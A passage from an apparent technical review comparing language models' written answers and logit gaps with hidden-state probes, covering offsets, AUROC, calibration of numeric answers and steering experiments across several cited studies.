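| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In "confabulation", the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer while the probe's probability is close to 50%. In "deception", the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer and the probe assigns high probability to the right one. They took the term "deception" from earlier work and did not mean that the model intends to mislead. In "heterogeneity", the model's answers are more accurate on some items and the probe is more accurate on others, which is why averaging the two can help.

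Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe made many errors there too. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues concluded that the probes' main advantage was better calibration on uncertain items, not a larger number of confident correct answers.

Training on labels probably explains part of the probe's advantage. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs, the accuracy of its answers was 6.9% higher than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0% higher on CREAK, but 1.7% lower on BoolQ.

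The experiment used one prompt per dataset and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. GPT-J's 50.4% accuracy on CREAK could mean that its logit gap contained no information about truth, or that an offset made the model give the same answer almost every time. The AUROC of the gap would have distinguished between these two explanations.

### Facts that a model never writes

A later study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), compared rankings instead of accuracies. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong.

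They pair right and wrong answers to the same question and measure knowledge as K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They call knowledge hidden if a score computed from hidden states gives a higher K than every score computed from output probabilities. The output scores were the probability of the answer's tokens, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is prompted to judge the answer.

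One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
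| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. Ranking by the probability of "True" gets five pairs right, counting ties as failures, so its K is 0.625. Ranking by the probability of the answer's tokens gives a K of 0.375.

The probe had a higher K than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher (for example, 0.84 rather than 0.60). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

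That limits how much the probe helps in practice. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the same probe reached 32.0%.

An offset cannot explain these results, since adding a constant to every score leaves K unchanged. But using the logit gap as the output score might have reduced the probe's lead. Gekhman and colleagues define P(True) as the full probability of the token "True", which also depends on the answer mass. Guo and colleagues found that this raw probability can rank answers much worse than the logit gap does.

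### A good ranking behind a constant answer

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) took all four measurements on one set of items. Each item listed premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, "YES or NO". The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas. Each valid conclusion had an invalid counterpart that differed by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation.

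Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered "YES" to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet its logit gap separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe reached 0.964. The probe's score comes from testing it on each of the 30 structures after training it and choosing its layer on the other 29.

The gap was positive for every item, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. To correct for this offset, the researchers fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. The threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71, so the best possible threshold should give about 80% accuracy, which is roughly what the fitted threshold achieved.

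Other repairs gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 50.0% |
| Content-free correction | 55.9% |
| Subtracting the median gap | 81.0% |
| One fitted threshold | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens | 90.2% |

The content-free correction failed because its estimate of the bias changed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Subtracting the median worked because exactly half of the items were valid. The worked examples had mostly the same effect as a new threshold. They lowered the mean gap from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 but hardly changed the gap's AUROC (0.880 before and 0.893 after). Reasoning raised accuracy beyond what any threshold could achieve, so it must have improved the ranking.

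Larger models had a different problem.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC, logit gap | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 4B model had almost no offset, so a new threshold barely helped. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, but its forced choices were slightly more accurate. The 8B model wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 replies, and 93.7% of the rest were correct. Someone who saw only the written answers might have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

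The probe's lead over the logit gap shrank from 0.076 to 0.010 and then 0.008, but the probe was still right on 63.4% of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong.

The probe relied partly on wording rather than logic. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because a sentence with an added negation often sounds odd. When the invalid version instead swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe also detected whether the conclusion followed.

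### Three explanations for an uninformative answer

Villuri and colleagues turned this comparison into a diagnosis for models whose answers do not distinguish the two classes.

| Explanation | AUROC of the gap | AUROC of the probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Subtracting a constant |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Nothing to read | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither |

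If the readout is misaligned, the hidden states contain the answer, but not along the direction that determines the logit gap. This case is closest to what people usually mean by hidden knowledge. "Nothing to read" means only that a linear probe doesn't find the answer, which the hidden states could still contain in another form.

The causes can also occur together. In the 0.6B model, the threshold accounted for most of the loss and the direction for a little. The d′ along the model's readout direction was 75% of the d′ along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, the two values were equal.

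The researchers built a task about an ant on a grid to test whether the diagnosis can return a negative result. The prompt lists moves such as "3 units left" and proposes a final position. Every wrong position is the right one for another item, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. With four to six moves, the gap had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests the model had not worked out the position. With two or three moves, the gap had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Under the normal model, those values correspond to a best accuracy of about 56% for the gap and 65% for the probe, so this result is closer to a misaligned readout than to a misplaced threshold. For the 1.7B model, whose gap had an AUROC of 0.799, a new threshold raised accuracy from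 52.5% to 70.9%.

The logic results also held under different wordings. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a large enough offset makes the model give the same answer to every question. The AUROC of the gap varied far less than accuracy did, which is more informative.

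Another 30 combinations used the letters "A" and "B" instead of meaningful words, and in the larger models the ranking could reverse. With one option order, the 4B model's gap had an AUROC of 0.03, which means the model separated the items almost perfectly but attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. None of the three explanations covers this case, and changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking.

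### How far the threshold explains hidden knowledge

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic experiment supports this for one type of task, with synthetic English items and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the large repair occurred only in a very small model.

The threshold explanation fails for K, because K depends only on rankings. Villuri and colleagues raise a second objection that could matter more. They had models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while the best hidden-state probe reached 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without a probe.

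The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, because the answers they studied were short names and their measure compared answers to the same question. Training a classifier only on the text of the questions and answers would test the objection directly.

### Answers that rank items backwards

Laubrock found that models' judgements of human and AI texts can rank the two in reverse, which a misplaced threshold cannot explain. On short chat messages, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 (an AUROC of about 0.28), while probes on the same messages had a median d′ of 1.35 across models.

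The probe's success on these messages does not show that the model had worked out who wrote them, because a classifier using only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on them. The useful cues also changed with the type of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on newspaper articles and applied it to the chat messages, it too ranked them backwards. A model that relies on the same cues everywhere could therefore be right about one kind of text and wrong about another, without any correct judgement hidden inside it.

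Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved the ranking in most cases but did not close the gap between base and post-trained models. A mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like therefore explains only part of the problem.

On average, post-training had made these judgements worse but had improved judgements of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in all six model families, both before and after post-training. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers, which could be at most 4.54 on this test.

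| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of Gemma have low answer mass, so their values are less certain. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, which is an offset, but their gaps also ranked the statements badly. Under the normal model, the best threshold would bring OLMo 2 to about 66% accuracy and leave Apertus, whose ranking was reversed, at 50%.

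In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated statements backwards. Its scores seemed to depend on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not", which may explain the error. After the models were fine-tuned on example conversations, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly.

### Reacting to a stated base rate

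Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If the gap measures the log-odds that a text is AI-written, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should add the same amount to every gap:

logit(0.8) − logit(0.2) = 2.77

The base models reacted too little, with average shifts between 0.18 and 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models reacted too much, with shifts between 3.67 and 10.93. OLMo 3 Think shifted by about 1.2.

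For a text whose evidence is evenly balanced, the probability should move from 0.20 to 0.80. A logit shift of 0.18 moves it only from 0.48 to 0.52, and a shift of 10.93 moves it from 0.004 to 0.996. In the post-trained models, the shift also varied between texts, so it was no longer a simple change of threshold.

Some of the overreaction occurs because post-trained models have larger gaps in general. Measured in standard deviations of the gaps within a class, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 before post-training and 2.0 to 5.3 after it. The shift also depended on the prompt's wording. For Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. A developer who needs probabilities for a known share of true items should therefore apply the correction with the formula given earlier rather than state the share in the prompt and rely on the model to adjust.

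### What intervention adds

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on the information a probe detects by changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the answer, as Marks and Tegmark did with their truth directions.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that judged whether a proposed answer was correct. They fitted a difference-of-means direction under the Yes/No format and added it to the hidden states three quarters of the way through the network, in units of one standard deviation of the hidden states along that direction. They then measured the logit gap between the response meaning "correct" and the one meaning "incorrect".

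| Format | Change in gap per unit | Same, direction from shuffled labels | Extra "correct" verdicts from −1 to +1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 2.39 | 0.002 | 9.3 points |
| A/B ("A" means correct) | 1.30 | 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| B/A ("B" means correct) | 0.46 | 0.005 | 2.7 points |

Random directions had even less effect than directions from shuffled labels, so the result is specific to the fitted direction. Reversing the letters also rules out the possibility that the direction merely favours the letter "A", because its effect under B/A would then be negative.

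It does favour "A" somewhat, though. Averaging the effects under the two letter formats, as in the swapping correction for answer bias, gives a push of 0.88 towards "correct", and half their difference gives one of 0.42 towards "A". The 2.39 under Yes/No may also include a push towards the word "Yes". At nine tenths of the network's depth, the effect under B/A was slightly negative (−0.16), so the finding applies to intermediate layers.

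The verdicts changed much less than the gaps. Changing the intervention from −1 to +1 unit raised the Yes/No gap by almost 4.8 on average, but only 9.3% more of the verdicts became "correct". Most gaps must have been too far from zero for the intervention to change their sign.

Laubrock used a different intervention to find where post-training changes an answer, running the same prompt through the base and fine-tuned models and copying hidden states from one into the other at chosen positions. Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 on textbook summaries before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Copying the base model's states for the summary into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 did not raise d′ (−0.11), but copying its states for the question after the summary restored it to 0.41.

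For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying these states never produced more than 23%. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model represents a statement as well as how it uses that representation.

To test whether training examples can determine the direction of the answers, Laubrock then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added questions about who wrote a German news text. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

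| Test texts | No added questions | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model's answers much better on three kinds of text but worse on chat messages, even though probes still separated the chat messages about as well as before. Laubrock therefore applied a probe fitted to news texts in the original base model to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the logit gaps of the model trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. The model trained on correct labels was evidently applying the cues for AI-written news to chat messages, where those cues indicate the wrong answer.

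### When the probe fails too

A probe can be as sensitive to the instruction as the model's answer is. Jang and colleagues fitted probes to the final hidden state just before the verdict, using the ordinary question ("Is the proposed answer correct?"), and then applied them without refitting to the negated question ("Is the proposed answer incorrect?").

To correct the probes, they ran the same input under different instructions and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Since the input is the same, the difference reflects the instruction. Across inputs, these differences concentrated in about eight directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix E, the corrected weights are

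w′ = w − EEᵀw

This step needs no labels, but fitting the original weights w does. The table gives AUROCs for judgements of correctness, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and response safety.

| Judgement | Question | Logit gap | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe fitted to this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ordinary | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
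| Correctness | Negated | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | Ordinary | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Entailment | Negated | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Safety | Negated | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The original probes failed on the negated questions, and for entailment and safety they did worse than the logit gap. Both the corrected probes and the newly fitted ones recovered the information, so it was still present. A weak result from a transferred probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

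Jang and colleagues also examined inputs on which the model contradicted itself, giving one judgement under the ordinary question and the opposite under the negated one. They fitted a probe to the model's own judgements under the ordinary question, whether right or wrong, and corrected it in the same way. The probe predicted these judgements from the negated question's hidden states with an AUROC of 0.953, so the original judgement was still readable when the model's answer had changed.

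The correction also worked in five other models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, it came within 0.007 of a newly fitted probe under negation. These replications included trivia questions but did not repeat the steering experiment.

In the table, a fitted probe beat the logit gap by only 0.002 to 0.027 with the ordinary question, but by 0.10 to 0.20 with the negated question. The smaller differences are in line with those that Villuri and colleagues found in their larger models. The amount of information that a model's answers leave out therefore depends on how the question is worded, and an estimate from one wording may not hold for another.

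## Numeric answers: number tokens, thresholds and regression probes

A true/false question has one natural logit gap because it has only two answers, but a question such as "27 + 15 = ?" has many possible answers, so a researcher must choose which wrong answers to compare with the correct one. The gap also depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

### Four gaps for one sum

Suppose a model has a single token for every number up to 999 and computes these invented logits after "27 + 15 =". All other tokens have negligible probability.

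| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 20.0 | 0.437 |
| 32 | 19.5 | 0.265 |
| 41 | 18.8 | 0.132 |
| 43 | 18.6 | 0.108 |
| 52 | 18.0 | 0.059 |
| 97 | 9.0 | 0.000007 |

The researcher can compare 42 with one wrong number or with all of them, divide the numbers at a threshold, or turn the sum into a true/false statement. The statement needs a separate prompt. Suppose that "True" has a logit of 17.0 on that prompt and "False" has a logit of 17.6.

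| Comparison | Formula | Gap | σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 against 41 | z(42) − z(41) | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| 42 against 97 | z(42) − z(97) | 11.00 | 0.99998 |
| 42 against all other numbers | z(42) − log(sum of exp(z(n)) over n ≠ 42) | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Above 40 against 40 or below | log(sum of exp(z(n)) over n > 40) − log(sum of exp(z(n)) over n ≤ 40) | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| "27 + 15 = 42. True or false?" | z(True) − z(False) | −0.60 | 0.35 |

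The gap against a single wrong number depends mainly on how plausible that number is. A model needs only a rough estimate to score 42 above 97, but it has to get the last digit right to score 42 above 41. The gap against 32, the result of forgetting to carry the 1, is only 0.5. Average gaps from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule to choose the wrong numbers. If the rule is to take the highest-scoring wrong number, the gap is positive exactly when the model ranks the correct number first.

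The gap against all other numbers can be negative even when 42 is the most likely answer, because the odds against 42 are the sum of the odds for each competitor:

exp(−0.5) + exp(−1.2) + exp(−1.4) + exp(−2) + exp(−11) = 1.29

The gap is −log 1.29, or −0.25. Adding more candidates can only lower it.

The threshold gap measures only which side of the threshold the model favours and does not depend on which number is correct. Raising the threshold from 40 to 42 changes the gap from 1.02 to −1.61, because 41 and 42 move to the lower side.

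The true/false gap uses a different readout direction from the number-token logits and has its own offset. A model that leans towards "False" may therefore label "27 + 15 = 42" false even though it would output 42 if asked for the sum. If its gap is −3 for "27 + 15 = 41" and negative but higher for "27 + 15 = 42", it still ranks the true statement above the false one.

The other gaps can have a similar bias, because a model may give some numbers higher logits whatever the question. One check is to measure the same gap on a second sum whose correct answer is the wrong answer to the first. Suppose z(42) − z(41) is 1.2 after "27 + 15 =" and 0.9 after "27 + 14 =". The separation between the two sums is then only 0.3, so most of the original gap came from a bias toward "42".

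### Numbers split into digits

The Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models have one token for every integer from 0 to 999, according to Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits. For these models, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log p(42) = log p("4") + log p("2" after "4") + log p(end after "42")

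The last term is necessary because the model might continue to 420 or 42.5. The terms must be log-probabilities, not logits, because each step has its own softmax denominator. When two numbers are compared, the denominators cancel only at steps where all the preceding digits match.

The most likely first digit may not begin the most likely number. Suppose the model always writes two digits and starts with "3" with probability 0.55 and "4" with probability 0.45. It then writes "2" with probability 0.40 after "3" and 0.90 after "4".

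| Answer | First digit | Second digit | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.220 |
| 42 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |

The gap in favour of 42 over 32 is log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 at the first digit and log(0.405/0.220) = 0.61 for the whole numbers. A program that always picks the most likely next token would write 32, although 42 is the more likely number.

The first digit also can't distinguish 42 from 41 or determine the size of the number, since "4" can begin 4, 42 or 4,200. To compare 42 with 41, a researcher can add "4" to the prompt and compare the logits of "2" and "1" as the next token. Comparing numbers of different lengths requires the full sum of their tokens' log-probabilities. If researchers divide that sum by the number of tokens, as they often do for long answers, they are no longer comparing the probabilities of the numbers.

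You can compute the probability that an answer exceeds a threshold without calculating each number's probability separately. For two-digit answers, the probability of a number above 40 is the probability that the first digit is 5 to 9, plus the probability that the first digit is 4 and the second is 1 to 9.

### Why "greater than" studies add up probabilities

Circuit studies look for a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used one such task to test methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. They measured

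D = (sum of p(y) for y from 42 to 99) − (sum of p(y) for y from 00 to 41)

For tasks with one right and one wrong token, such as choosing between two names, they used the logit gap. They used a different measure here, probably because 58 endings are correct, so no single pair of logits represents the task.

Like the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) earlier, D combines the answer mass A (here the total for all 100 two-digit endings) with the log-odds g of a correct ending against a wrong one:

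D = A × (2σ(g) − 1)

| Correct endings | Wrong endings | D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 2.89 |
| 0.949 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 6.86 |
| 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 2.89 |

From the first row to the second, the log-odds more than double but D rises by only 0.098. In the third row, the log-odds are the same as in the first, but D is a tenth as large because the model rarely continues with a year.

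D lies between −1 and 1, so one extreme sentence cannot dominate an average. The log-odds measure the preference separately from the answer mass, but a tiny change in the probability of rare wrong endings can change them a lot. They are also not a weighted sum of the hidden state, and neither is any other gap pooled with log-sum-exp.

Both measures depend on how many endings are correct. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 100 endings would have a D of 0.16 for a war that began in 1741 and −0.82 for one that began in 1790. Hanna and colleagues also ran each sentence with the start year changed to end in "01" and measured D using the original sets of correct and incorrect endings. Subtracting this second value from the first removes the imbalance. They scored a circuit by how much of the difference it preserved. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence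 that different alterations to the sentence can lead to different circuits for the same task.

### Calibration of numeric answers

Each threshold turns a numeric question into a true/false one. In the addition example, the model assigns a probability of 0.74 to an answer above 40 and 0.17 to one above 42. Given many questions, a researcher can check such probabilities with a reliability diagram. When a threshold is far from any plausible answer, the true/false question is easy and makes the average error look small, so it is best to choose informative thresholds in advance.

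Another option is to use every threshold. Suppose a model gives the following distribution for a question whose correct answer is 43.

| Value | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this value or less, F | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Is the correct answer this value or less? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences between the last two rows add up to 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.60. This total is the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numeric answers. Lower scores are better.

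Interval coverage is easier to interpret. The interval from 41 to 43 has a probability of 0.8, and here it contains the correct answer. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of intervals with that probability should contain the correct answer. Higher coverage means the intervals are too wide, and lower coverage means they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

The probability integral transform (PIT) shows which of these problems is present. For each question, it records how much of the predicted distribution lies at or below the correct answer y:

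u = F(y)

If a model is calibrated and its predictions are continuous, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because 10% of the answers should fall below the predicted 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. With whole numbers, F rises in steps, so the program draws u at random between F(y − 1) and F(y), which are 0.7 and 0.9 in the example.

Suppose ten questions produce these values of u:

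0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.81, 0.93, 0.96, 0.99

The central 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it contains the correct answer when u is between 0.1 and 0.9. That happens for four of the ten questions, so the coverage is 40%. The values cluster at both ends, which means the distributions are too narrow. If they clustered only near 1, the model's numbers would be too low, and if they clustered around 0.5, the distributions would be too wide. A real check needs far more than ten questions.

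As with a low ECE, good coverage doesn't guarantee useful predictions. A model that always predicted the overall distribution of answers in the dataset would have correct coverage and uniform u values, but very wide intervals. Reporting the interval width or the ranked probability score reveals this.

### When the prompt states the probabilities

Some prompts imply how likely each answer is. If a bag contains 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a randomly drawn marble is red with a probability of about 50%. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7% when completing a sentence about such a draw. The log-odds of "red" were 5.8 instead of 0.01.

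They tested 12 models, all now obsolete, on about 200,000 problems involving coloured marbles, short stories with two possible outcomes, and random draws from a range of whole numbers. They added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each option and measured the distance between each model's distribution and the correct one. When two options share all the probability, this distance is 1.41 times the error in either option's probability. GPT-4o's average distance of 0.40 on the marble problems therefore corresponds to an error of about 28 percentage points.

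A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option had a distance of 0.15 on the marble problems and 0.17 on the stories. No model did better on either set. Post-training usually raised the answer mass, for example from 0.38 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B on the marbles, but it also concentrated the probability on one option. GPT-4o mini often favoured whichever option came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second.

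The researchers had instructed the post-trained models to match the numbers, so favouring the more common colour went against the instructions, even though it is the best single guess. Making the best guess also wouldn't explain why the order of the colours matters. The newer models in Laubrock's experiment with stated base rates did not follow the stated number correctly either.

### Probes for the size of a number

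A regression probe predicts a number, rather than a true/false label, from a hidden state. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used such probes to study questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". They created 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits before the decimal point and wrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

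Their magnitude probe reads the hidden state h at the last token of a number x. It uses ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

sum of (log₂ x − w · h − b)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

with λ = 1. On the log scale, an error of 1 means that the estimate is off by a factor of two, whether the number is 50 or 5 million. Without the logarithm, the largest numbers would dominate the fit.

For Mistral 7B, a probe on the best layer had a median relative error of about 2.3%, but accuracy depends on the format. A probe trained only on ordinary notation explained 56% of the variance (R²) in the log-magnitudes of numbers in scientific notation. A probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for numbers in ordinary notation. Training on both notations raised this to over 99.8%. On numbers from scientific papers, a probe trained on such papers explained 51% of the variance and had a median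 error of 19%.

The researchers then used the probes to compare the two numbers in a question. Comparing the two estimated magnitudes worked poorly when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained to predict the log of their ratio from the hidden state at the end of the prompt did better at every ratio. A logistic classifier trained at the same position to predict which number was larger was much more accurate on close pairs in four of the seven open models. In those four, that hidden state appears to contain the result of a comparison as well as the two magnitudes.

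The table compares this classifier with the answers the models write when given one worked example. The last two columns show the written answers after fine-tuning on the 8,000 training pairs. The first of these columns uses ordinary fine-tuning, and the second adds the classifier's loss to the training objective.

| Model | Written answer | Classifier | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with classifier loss |
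|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

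GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not available, answered 94.2% correctly. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

The difference between the first two columns overstates how much the models fail to express. Llama 2 always chose the position that held the right answer in the worked example, and switched when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. Its accuracy of about 50% may therefore reflect an offset toward one position. The classifier also learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, and most of its advantage disappeared when the models were fine-tuned on the same pairs.

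More examples in the prompt removed the position bias from Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, but the small models still guessed when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. GPT-4.1 and its mini version were right on 75% to 85% of those pairs. The results for close pairs are the best evidence that the answers really differ from the hidden states.

Adding the classifier's loss raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, although it slightly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. They didn't alter hidden states while the original models were answering, so the experiment doesn't show that those models use the information the probe finds.

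### Recovering a whole distribution

When a number takes several tokens, estimating the model's distribution over numbers usually requires sampling many answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether a probe could predict this distribution before the model writes any digits. They gave Llama 2 7B a list of numbers from a time series, sampled 100 continuations, and trained probes on the hidden states at the final comma.

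These probes are small neural networks, not linear probes, that use the last eight layers together. One part predicts the number's order of magnitude, and the other predicts its value after division by that power of ten. The first was right more than 90% of the time. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probes estimated the model's average prediction with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for averaging the series. The error was higher (0.015) for the answer the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. That answer depends on a sequence of separate choices, as in the example with 32 and 42.

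To predict a quantile τ, the probe minimises the pinball loss over the samples. For an estimate q and a sample y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

For the 90th percentile, an estimate q that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. The average loss is smallest when 90% of the samples lie below q.

On synthetic series, the probe's 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the model's own samples, and its 90% intervals contained about 91%. This shows that the probe describes the model's distribution well, but not that the model is calibrated. If the model's distribution were far too narrow, a perfect probe's intervals would be too narrow as well. Testing calibration would require measuring how often the intervals contain the values that actually came next.

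Piskorz and colleagues compared point predictions with those values. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 from averaging 100 samples. The probe was about as accurate as an average of 20 to 25 samples, so once trained it needs much less compute than sampling.

For real series, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples when the probe's training data included other series from the same collections. Coverage fell to 82.1% for new collections and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic series.

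The researchers conclude that the model does much of the work of predicting the number before it starts writing it. Alternatively, the hidden states may mainly represent the series, and the probe may learn to make the forecast itself. Training an equally flexible network to predict the model's samples from the original numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why a periodic probe can succeed where a linear one fails

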